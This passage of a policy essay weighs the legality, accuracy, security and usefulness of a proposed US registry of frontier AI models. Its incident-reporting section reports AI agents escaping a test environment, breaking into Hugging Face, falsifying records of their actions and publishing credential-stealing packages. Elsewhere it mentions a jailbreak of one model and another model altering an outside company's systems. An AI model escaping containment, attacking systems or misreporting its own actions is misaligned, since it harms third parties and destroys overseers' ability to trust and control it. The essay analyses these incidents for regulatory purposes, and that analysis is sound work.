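A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude nearly all openly released models, provided that modified versions don't inherit the compute of the original. If they do, a registered family as popular as Qwen could bring in some 200 filings a day, more than the number of frontier models expected in several years. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Many of the filings would describe copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware or converted to another format, and officials would learn almost nothing from them.

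Regulators could get much of the useful information from Hugging Face instead of a registry. The site tracks which models people have used as a base for others, and researchers already use these records, as in *The ATOM Report* (2026). The records wouldn't show a private product such as Composer 2, and an uploader can leave out or misstate a model's origin. Still, asking one site for its records seems far more practical than asking 200 people a day to fill in a registration form.

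### Public knowledge and concentrated power

Critics also worry that registration would reduce what the public knows about AI. Researchers who can download a model can test it without the developer's permission, study its internal workings and retrain it to see what changes. Howard quotes the policy analyst Alex Engler, who argued that open models spread knowledge of how AI works and challenge the dominance of large technology companies. A ban on using unregistered models could stop this research, though a requirement to file a form would not.

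The evidence in the House investigation, for example, includes work by independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Under a broad ban, American researchers might not have been able to run those tests lawfully until the models' developers registered. This would protect the least cooperative developers from scrutiny, so an exemption for research and security testing seems essential.

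Much about a model can remain unknown even when its weights are open. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that a widely used definition of open source requires. A registry that required developers to describe their data would give officials information they couldn't get by downloading the model. However, the public would gain nothing from a confidential filing, so critics can reasonably ask why an open developer should tell the government what it hasn't told everyone else. Publishing the information would satisfy both officials and critics, but it would expose trade secrets.

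Howard mainly argues that requiring AI models to be guaranteed safe would concentrate power in a few companies. He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few companies with the full model can then study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one, while everyone else falls behind. If AI becomes extremely powerful, so will those companies, and people who want the same power will try to steal the weights or build their own models.

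Howard published this essay in July 2023, two days before Hadfield and colleagues proposed their registry, and he was attacking licensing and mandatory safety standards. His argument applies only to rules that keep models from being open. It doesn't apply to a registry that only requires developers to file facts, because they could still publish their weights. In the same essay, Howard supports requiring developers to disclose how they built a model. His objection would apply to a registry if officials could refuse or suspend an open model's registration because it might be misused, since any capable open model might be.

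Open models have done well since he wrote, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Their success doesn't show that he was wrong about concentration, because the United States never adopted the rules he opposed.

### Thresholds and large companies

Defenders of registration reply that a high threshold exempts ordinary open projects and that the biggest open-weight developers are large companies. The second point is mostly right. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. On December 1, Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model so far. The cost of a filing would be negligible for all of these companies.

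Open models are also close enough to closed ones in capability that leaving them out is hard to justify. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each major open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because its score hadn't changed. Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. These measures compare only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Even so, officials who want to know about frontier models should probably also want to know about models three to six months behind them.

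A threshold of 10^26 might not include those models. Raschka's catalogue labels Ergo as a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time. Only the active ones count in the usual estimate of compute, so Ergo would reach the threshold only if

6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × D = 10^26

which gives D, the number of training tokens, as about 3 × 10^14. That is 19 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. With a more ordinary 30 trillion tokens, Ergo's pretraining would have taken about 10^25 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's. Later training would add to the total, but it would have to be very heavy to make up the difference.

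The first defense of the threshold is that it exempts hobbyists, but it probably also exempts Ergo, Amazon's best open model. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might cover Ergo without covering many volunteers, because the computing would still cost millions of dollars. A company test such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's would also cover Amazon while exempting small projects.

### Notice before an irreversible release

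The best argument for including open models is that open release can't be undone. If officials learn of a danger in a closed model after launch, the developer can still change it, but if the weights are public, copies may already be on thousands of machines. A filing before release is therefore more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how this could work. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reported on October 23 that customers could use the model through Moonshot's service and that the company had promised to release the weights by November 4. During those twelve days, officials could have tested the model while Moonshot still controlled it. They could also have asked about its ability to write working cyberattacks, which Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi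 K3.1 Pro*.

A twelve-day gap won't always exist. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer whose first public release is the weights could file in the morning and publish that afternoon. A useful rule would require notice a fixed time before the weights are released, perhaps two to four weeks. This would delay the release, which might matter less to an open project with no other product than to a company losing sales.

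MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a related point about the administration's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently leave out open models. He notes that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and that Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. He thinks it would make no sense to test the new model less because its weights will be public. This seems right, and it supports early notice more strongly than later updates, which an open developer can do little with.

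### Foreign models anyone can download

An American registry has the least power over foreign open models, which are now the most important open models in the country. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the House investigators. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. If Chinese developers didn't file, many American filings would name a base model that wasn't in the registry.

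The government could make registration a condition of doing business in the United States, which might persuade a developer with paying American customers to register. But Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A developer that earns nothing from these users loses little if the law bars them from using its models, and it may even be content to let American officials take the blame.

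MacCarthy would enforce a ban on dangerous models, a much stricter rule than registration, through the companies that host them. He argues that people generally need either a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. His argument is fairly convincing for the largest models, since few businesses own machines that can run trillions of parameters. Enforcement through hosts works badly for small models, and models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of past downloads among those whose size is known. It also does nothing about copies that people already have or about servers abroad. MacCarthy acknowledges the problem of foreign servers and proposes cooperation with China.

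A simpler way to fill in the missing entries is for officials to download a foreign model, record its size and design, test it and write the entry themselves, which they can do without anyone's permission. They wouldn't learn about its training data or exact compute, and they would get no warning before release. But the entry would still be usable, and American companies that adapt the model could refer to it in their own notices.

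Registration still wouldn't show who uses an openly released model. The House investigators had to get that information from the companies, and IANS notes that spending figures are little help when the model is free. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigators' recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The investigators also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive uses in critical infrastructure.

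A bill of materials would work better than developer registration in the Cursor case. Anysphere knows which model it started from and is subject to American law, whether or not Moonshot cooperates. The government could require one first from its own contractors and from operators of power grids and banks, where an unknown model could do the most damage, and exempt hobbyists and small projects.

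## Whether a registry would be lawful, accurate and secure

The government needs legal authority to demand registry filings because it can't count on companies to cooperate the way DoorDash did when House investigators asked which Chinese models it used. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get industry to supply the military.

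### The Defense Production Act

One section of the Act lets the president require anyone to submit reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to carry out the Act, and says this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that section in its Federal Register notice. It argued that makers of military aircraft, tanks and surveillance equipment already use AI, and that the most advanced models could improve their products. The bureau said the government might have to encourage companies to build such models, and so needed to know who was building them. It said the government also needed test results because an unreliable model could kill someone, and security details because an enemy might disable a model that the military depended on. The bureau added that the government had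 to prepare the defense industry for enemies who used AI to develop weapons.

In October 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It said AI was not an emergency and objected that the reporting would be "ongoing and indefinite". The National Taxpayers Union raised similar concerns in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*.

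Mehra (2025) makes the most detailed version of the objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. She concedes that the wording on reports is broad, but argues that the president can use it only for the Act's purpose, which is to ensure that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. Earlier presidents used the Act to stockpile minerals, build the Alaska pipeline and speed up vaccine production. AI, by contrast, was not in short supply, and the 2023 executive order behind the rule also covered discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. She suspects that the reports were really meant to inform future regulation. A court might therefore apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in a statute that doesn't clearly grant it.

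The government seems to have had the better argument on the text. Mehra's best evidence comes from the order's wider aims, while the bureau justified the reporting rule almost entirely by defense needs. She also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and the bureau's rule partly overlapped with such a requirement.

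The indefinite reporting duty is harder to defend. The bureau normally uses this power to survey an industry and write an assessment, as it began to do with its one-time AI survey in January 2024. Quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision than a study, although nothing in the quoted wording limits the government to asking once. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide. The Act also needs regular renewal, and according to Lawfare, Congress had most recently extended it through September 2026.

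A new federal statute would resolve this objection, because Congress could explicitly authorize the reports. Mehra doubts that Congress would pass one, since it had introduced more than 120 AI bills and enacted only a handful. She also worries that lawmakers would give broad powers to an agency that relied on the leading companies for its expertise. That is a reason to draft the statute carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the statute would be lawful. States don't need the Defense Production Act, but no state or federal statute can override the First Amendment.

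### When a filing counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have this protection too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome of a case often depends on which of these tests the court chooses:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
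- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than it needs to.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

Until recently, courts usually applied the lenient test to factual disclosures by businesses. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion was a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let a city require warnings about cell phone radiation, but in 2024 it blocked a law requiring social media companies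 to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation.

The first AI case concerns a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on twelve topics, such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on March 4, 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, for example by showing whether a model had trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, though it had "a distinct possibility of prevailing".

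xAI's appeal is still open. The Ninth Circuit heard it on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI hasn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state. It argues that accurate information about commercial products deserves a relaxed test.

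A climate case may be a better guide for now. On November 9, a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws in a suit brought by business groups. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the groups included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had also complained about the Commerce Department's AI rule. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but found that it probably couldn't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that the court objected to the risk assessments because they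 required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

The table applies these rulings to the kinds of information a registry might collect. The comparisons are rough, and both rulings came early in their cases.

| What the developer files | Closest comparison | Outlook in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, training compute, hardware | A company's own emissions | Good |
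| Sources and size of the training data | California's training data summaries | Fairly good, but under appeal |
| Results of tests the developer has already run | A company's own emissions, loosely | Fairly good |
| Facts about a base model that another company built | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Doubtful if the developer has to estimate them |
| A forecast of catastrophic risk | Climate risk assessments | Poor if courts see the subject as contested |

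The 2024 registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues would mostly hold up in court, since developers would report facts about their own models under nearly all of its headings. The state laws are more open to challenge. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state could reply that it lets each company choose its method. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks. That should help the state in court, because the company isn't adopting the state's opinion.

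If only officials could read the filings, the government would need a different justification for the registry, such as national security. Bernal upheld the training data summaries because buyers could use them, and the climate panel had investors in mind, but confidential filings wouldn't inform either group. They would also still be subject to the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a California law that required online companies to report on the risks their products posed to children. The companies would have given those reports to the state attorney general in confidence, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the reports had to include the companies' opinions. A confidential list of facts would probably fare better in court, and it would largely answer xAI's complaint about rivals.

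Governments may also need evidence that registration works. In the climate case, the court relied on studies finding that mandatory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI registry. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of losing the whole law by putting facts and risk assessments in separate provisions and stating that one survives if a court strikes down the other. A lower court must now decide whether the lawful part of California's emissions law can stand without the unlawful part.

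New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there may reach different conclusions. The state's registration form would probably still survive a legal challenge, because it requires names, addresses and owners.

### Checking the facts

Letting companies choose how they assess risks helps California defend its law, but it also makes their disclosures hard to check, because officials will struggle to show that a company assessed a risk wrongly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

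A factual registry would be easier to verify, but some claims would still need an audit. Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under a threshold of 10^26. Its cloud provider confirms that it rented the equivalent of one million A100 chips for a week. At their rated speed, those chips could have done about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If the chips ran at 50% of that speed, the developer is telling the truth. At 55%, they would have done about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and the model should have been registered. Rental records show how long the developer had the chips but not what fraction of their rated speed they ran at, so someone would have to inspect the training logs.

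Other claims are even harder to check, because an official can't tell from a form whether a developer left a dataset off its list, whether its testers tried hard to find dangerous abilities, or whether its guards and passwords match the written security plan. SIIA asked the Commerce Department to follow the compute-counting principles that a group of leading developers had agreed on. Those principles would help officials compare honest filings but wouldn't help them detect dishonest ones.

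The office could probably afford the audits. If each one took two specialists four weeks, auditing all of the roughly 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2028 would take six people a year. Auditing a random quarter of them would take only two. Hiring these specialists may be harder than paying them, because AI companies compete for the same people. One writer of a recent Carnegie Endowment report on California's law has since moved to the state office that receives incident reports, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

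That report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November, just over a year after the law passed. It supports the law's basic bargain, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies check it. But it says that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first. These basic matters are unsettled even though the law has been in force since January, which supports the critics who say that governments ask for information before they can check it. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote the first registry proposal and the critique by Guha and colleagues.

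Officials can get some help from outsiders. California's law requires the state to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly recommended that the Commerce Department let employees and third parties report voluntarily. It also wanted the department to be able to request reports between quarters, so that it wouldn't miss a sudden breakthrough. Tips from employees could help a registry office choose which filings to audit, which would be especially useful if it could audit only a few.

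### What happened with drug trials and hedge funds

Critics can point to ClinicalTrials.gov, a much older public registry, where the legal duty did little by itself. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them on the site and post the results, normally within a year of finishing. In January 2020, an investigation by the journal *Science* found that sponsors had broken the reporting rules in almost 55% of the trials it sampled. The government had imposed no penalties, although the law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day.

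The Food and Drug Administration has since become somewhat stricter. In April 2021, more than a decade after Congress passed the relevant law in 2007, it issued its first formal notice of noncompliance. The notice gave the drug company Acceleron 30 days to post its results or risk a fine.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because an AI office could be just as reluctant to punish a company it relies on for information. But officials would notice a missing filing much more easily among a few dozen models than among thousands of trials. And the drug trial evidence is mostly about results that sponsors posted late or not at all, with little on whether the results they did post were accurate.

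Research on hedge funds, a type of private investment fund, provides evidence on accuracy. Colleen Honigsberg, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the critique by Guha and colleagues, found that funds misreported their returns less when they were subject to registration rules. She linked the improvement to changes inside the funds, such as hiring or switching auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission required many hedge fund advisers to register by February 2006, a court threw out that rule that June, and Congress brought back a registration requirement in 2010. These reversals make it less likely that another industry trend explains the results.

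This is the best evidence that registration can make companies more honest, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. A fund's returns are numbers that researchers can test for signs of manipulation, such as a suspicious shortage of small losses. Accountants also know what an accurate return looks like, but nobody has an equally settled standard for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The Commission could also inspect registered advisers, so the hedge fund rules involved more than filling in a form.

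If auditors account for much of the improvement, an AI registry without audits might achieve very little of it. Illinois will require audits, which should soon provide some evidence. Researchers could compare what the same companies publish there with what they publish in California and New York.

### Incidents that the reporting rules missed

Incident reports have to supplement a registry, but they have gaps too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that about 1,200 AI agents were involved, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents falsified the records of what they had done. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, but it isn't clear that the law required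 the report.

The AI Act tells providers of the largest models to report any "serious incident", but it borrowed its definition from rules for finished AI products. An incident counts if it leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

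Property seems to mean physical objects here, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't damage any. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

The other problem was that the Act clearly covers models on the EU market, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI released a second model involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act. If only the internal model had taken part, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

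LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain how OpenAI handled two other incidents. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report this to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It may simply have applied the definition as written, in which case it broke no rule, even though the regulator got no report of the RubyGems incident.

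California's definition has similar gaps. By LawAI's count, three of its four categories of critical incident apply only after physical harm has happened. If a foreign government steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer often won't have to report it. The fourth category, deception by a model, resembles New York's and leaves the developer to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially risen. The law also applies only to incidents involving models above 10^26 FLOP. Public data doesn't show whether the internal model that attacked Hugging Face was that large.

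When an incident qualifies, the report can be very short, and the law does not authorize the emergency services office that receives it to demand a technical investigation. As in New York, the summaries of internal risks that large developers send cover only the assessments they choose to make, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

LawAI would require developers to report certain events even if they cause no harm, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. This is a clear improvement, because a developer can detect stolen weights much more easily than a rise in the risk of catastrophe. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of their compute. The state could compel records and testimony, and companies would have to keep evidence for five years. The governor has already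 ordered officials to recommend changes to the law, including a broader definition of an incident.

These changes would also help with verification. If a developer states in its registry entry that it tests models without internet access, an investigation after an escape would show whether that was true. LawAI also wants companies to report near misses. Companies might hide these if they feared punishment, so LawAI suggests that the EU consider protecting companies that report them, as aviation regulators do. The protection would have to exclude false reports, or it would reward the behavior that audits are supposed to catch.

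### Keeping the filings safe

A thief could learn more from filings that are detailed enough for officials to check. None of the main registry proposals would have the government hold model weights, which would be the most valuable thing to steal, but a full registry would still contain other secrets. A rival could use the descriptions of training methods and data to improve its own models. A foreign intelligence service might care more about which models had done well on tests of dangerous abilities, where their developers kept the weights and how they protected them. At present, a spy has to break into each company separately to learn this, whereas a central database would hold it all in one place.

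The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive", but its rule required companies to email their quarterly notices. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password gives little protection if someone has broken into the inbox. It asked for an isolated system with strict controls on who could copy data out of it. It suggested, as a possible model, a portal run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks.

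In January 2024, intruders broke into a different CISA system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti. The tool held surveys of dangerous chemicals at industrial sites, assessments of how someone might attack the sites, and their security plans. It also held personal details of workers whom the government had checked for links to terrorism. CISA said that the data was encrypted and that it had found no evidence of theft, but it couldn't rule out unauthorized access. In June, it notified the people and companies affected.

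The chemical program is a close parallel to an AI registry, which would also hold descriptions of dangerous things and of how their owners protect them. The law behind the program had expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in, so the government could no longer require companies to file, but it still had their earlier filings. An AI registry could be in the same position after a repeal or a court ruling, so its statute should say when the office must delete old filings.

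Better AI will probably make such break-ins easier. The Carnegie report notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A registry of the most capable models would therefore need to be secure against attacks by some of those models.

Confidentiality laws keep officials from releasing companies' filings to journalists or competitors, but they don't stop hackers from stealing them. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can't disclose what companies file unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

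Sharing incident reports adds to the security risk because each copy needs protecting. California may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. IAPS would go further and have the Commerce Department sort safety information and send it to whoever needs it. LawAI complains that California can't warn other developers who might suffer the same failure. Sharing more widely would make the information more useful but also create more places to steal it from. The office receiving a report could reduce this risk by sending other developers a short warning about the failure and keeping the original to itself.

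Advocates have mainly tried to limit what the office holds. McKernon and colleagues, for example, would ask for only a high-level description of a model's architecture. This makes a stolen filing less useful to a rival, but also makes it less useful to an auditor. A better solution for the most sensitive material is to leave it with the developer and let officials read it there. The registry would then record the date an inspector saw the security plan, without holding a copy. Inspections take time, though, and officials might need the plan urgently after a theft, when the company's own systems could be down.

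Publishing the whole database would leave nothing in it to steal, but it would give its secrets to everyone. If everything were kept confidential, outsiders could not tell whether an AI office was failing to chase late filings. *Science* could count the missing drug trial results only because ClinicalTrials.gov is public. LawAI notes that the public in California gets only a yearly summary of incident reports, which makes it hard to judge how the state handles any particular one.

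The office could publish when each filing was due, when it arrived and whether anyone had audited it, while keeping the technical answers confidential. This information would be of little use to a thief or a rival, but it would let journalists check whether companies filed on time and whether officials acted when they didn't.

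## Whether information without power to intervene is useful

Suppose the filings are prompt, accurate and safe from thieves. Critics can still object that an official who reads about a danger may be unable to do anything about it. A filing prevents harm only if four things happen in order:

1. The filing reaches the office.
2. An official reads it and recognizes the danger.
3. The law allows somebody to respond in a way that reduces the danger.
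4. The response comes before the harm.

A registry supplies the first step and helps with the second, but the chain fails if any step fails. If each of the four steps independently worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work about 41% of the time (0.8^4). If the third step worked only 10% of the time because officials had few legal powers, that figure would fall to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better registration form can't make up for a missing response, and why new powers help little if the filing arrives on launch day.

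### A truthful filing one week before launch

In a hypothetical case where the 2024 registry proposal is law, a company files for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP one week before its planned release. The company's tests found that the model can take over the control software of a water treatment plant without human help. The company thinks its safeguards will stop customers from using this ability, and it reports all of this truthfully.

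The filing arrives with a week to spare, which is partly luck, since the proposal sets no minimum notice.

An official would probably notice the problem. McKernon and colleagues suggest that the form ask for the results of red-team exercises, including successful attempts to get around the model's safety measures. With so few models above the threshold, somebody would have time to read it. It would be harder to judge whether the result is as bad as it sounds. The office wouldn't have the model and couldn't repeat the test, so the official would have to ask the company.

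If the official is convinced by Wednesday, they can ask the company to wait, and the company might agree, since ignoring such a warning would look terrible if something went wrong. The official can also alert the agencies that protect water systems, if the confidentiality rules allow it, or look for some other law that the release would break. But the company has done everything the registration law requires. On Monday the public page lists the model as registered, and any business that checks will learn that it may use the model.

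### What the registry can punish

The registry proposals do include a serious power, which is to ban the use of unregistered models. Hadfield and colleagues would extend the ban to models removed from the register over deceptive or inadequate filings. McKernon and colleagues would fine customers who violate it, from small sums for individuals to a substantial share of annual turnover for large organizations. A developer whose model lost its registration would therefore lose most of its business customers.

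The key question is which conduct triggers the power to intervene. The table shows how the 2023 and 2024 proposals would apply to five developers whose models are all above the threshold.

| What the developer does | What the office can do |
| --- | --- |
| Never files | Treat the model as illegal to deploy or use, and fine the developer |
| Files false information about a dangerous model | Remove the model from the register and fine the developer |
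| Runs no safety tests and says so | Nothing |
| Truthfully reports a safe model | Nothing |
| Truthfully reports a dangerous model | Nothing |

This follows from McKernon and colleagues' decision not to set mandatory standards. Without a standard, a complete and honest filing has nothing to fail.

If two companies build the same dangerous model and one lies about it, the office can remove only that company's model. An official who wanted the honest company's model off the market would have a reason to search its form for mistakes. This would be a poor way to make a safety decision because the outcome would depend on how careful the company's lawyers were. Hadfield's 2026 "off-switch" avoids this problem because officials could use it against an honestly reported danger.

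### City registers and the appearance of control

Some critics think a register without power can be worse than useless, because it makes people believe that somebody is in control. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made a similar argument in *Dutch Comfort*, a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had written favorably about the algorithm registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Each register lists a limited number of the automated systems the city uses. Cath and Jansen argued that the registers serve as "ethics theater", helping to normalize and depoliticize such systems even though governments have already done harm with automated systems in welfare.

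City registers are an imperfect comparison for a national registry of large models. A city register describes tools that the city itself runs and can switch off, so a city that keeps a harmful system does so by choice. A national registry would describe private companies' products, and officials might want to stop a harmful one but lack the power to do so. City registers also exist to inform residents, whereas the main proposals for a national registry would keep nearly everything confidential.

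The worry about appearances does apply here, though. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving registered developers a digital certificate and a logo to display publicly, and at one point call it a "stamp of approval". In the water plant example, the dangerous model would carry that logo. They want the mark to show only that the developer has filed, but customers could easily think the government had found the model safe. The same report warns of "safety-washing", in which the public comes to believe a model is safe because of weak tests. A registry could reduce the problem by dropping the logo and stating on the public page that no official has approved the model.

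### What officials can do with information alone

Advocates reply that officials can use a registry in several ways even if they can't block anything. Most of these uses have precedents in other industries, but a precedent doesn't show that a practice works.

Even if a regulator has no power to intervene, a registry can identify who is legally responsible for a model, as corporate registration does for companies. This is valuable when the developer is obscure, but it adds little for the biggest developers, such as Google, whose legal representatives are already easy to find.

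Registration can also connect incident reports to models. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of unique identifiers for medical devices and separately collects reports of injuries, so officials can see when several reports concern the same product. If three hospitals reported similar failures in products with different names, an AI registry could show that the products used the same underlying model. But it would need filings from the companies that adapt models, and the 2024 proposal is weak on those. McKernon and colleagues cite no figures on how many injuries the medical databases have prevented. The FDA can also keep a risky device off the market, so the information is more useful to it than it would be to a registry office without that power.

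The Federal Select Agent Program is the nearest precedent for enforcing weapons laws. It keeps a national database of organizations that handle certain dangerous substances, including disease organisms. These organizations must disclose which substances they have, who has access and how they keep them secure. A government would want similar information about an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But officials also inspect the laboratories and check the backgrounds of key people, so the program doesn't show what a database can do by itself.

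The claim that a registry builds expertise is plausible, and aviation offers some indirect evidence for it. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft, and McKernon and colleagues say that investigators blamed shortcomings in that process after a series of failures and crashes. They conclude that the government should run the registry itself rather than hire outsiders. The case shows the danger of relying on a company's own judgment, but not that reading forms would teach officials enough to replace that judgment, especially if they never had to make decisions based on the forms.

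Legislators could also use filings to decide which rules are needed. This use fits a registry best, since it needs no power over any particular model, but it is slow. In the water plant example, Congress would not pass a law by Monday, though it might pass one before another company built a similar model. Legislators would also need to see the evidence. If the filings were confidential, legislators would have to rely on summaries from the office or on closed briefings.

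Companies may behave better when they have to report, and this use of a registry has the best-measured outcomes, though advocates stress it less. The studies of hedge funds and of emissions reporting both found better behavior, even though a duty to report emissions doesn't require a company to cut them. This is evidence that information can help without a power to block. But investors and customers could read the emissions reports, and inspectors could visit the hedge fund advisers. A confidential registry without inspections would have neither source of pressure.

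### Acting under other laws

Officials may also find the power they need in another law, as they did in June. *Check Before Launch*, an argument for mandatory testing by the think tank Third Way, reports that the government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards, and had told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office, gives a somewhat different reason, reporting that Lieu attributed the restrictions on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, to their advanced hacking abilities.

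Critics of a pure registry can cite this case as evidence that officials with a strong legal power can act without a registry. Advocates can argue that the officials had poor information. According to Third Way, nobody had systematically determined that Fable 5 was riskier than other models, and the warning came from another company. With comparable filings for every frontier model, officials could at least have checked whether rival models had the same weakness.

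The advocates' reading seems more persuasive because it answers the claim that information is useless without a new power to block. A registry could have improved a decision the government was going to make anyway. But export control law is meant to keep technology from foreigners, and it is poorly suited to a model that endangers Americans at home. Third Way also complains that decisions made this way are opaque and ad hoc, and says the $15 million budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is too small for reliable and systematic testing.

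### What the proposals of 2026 would add

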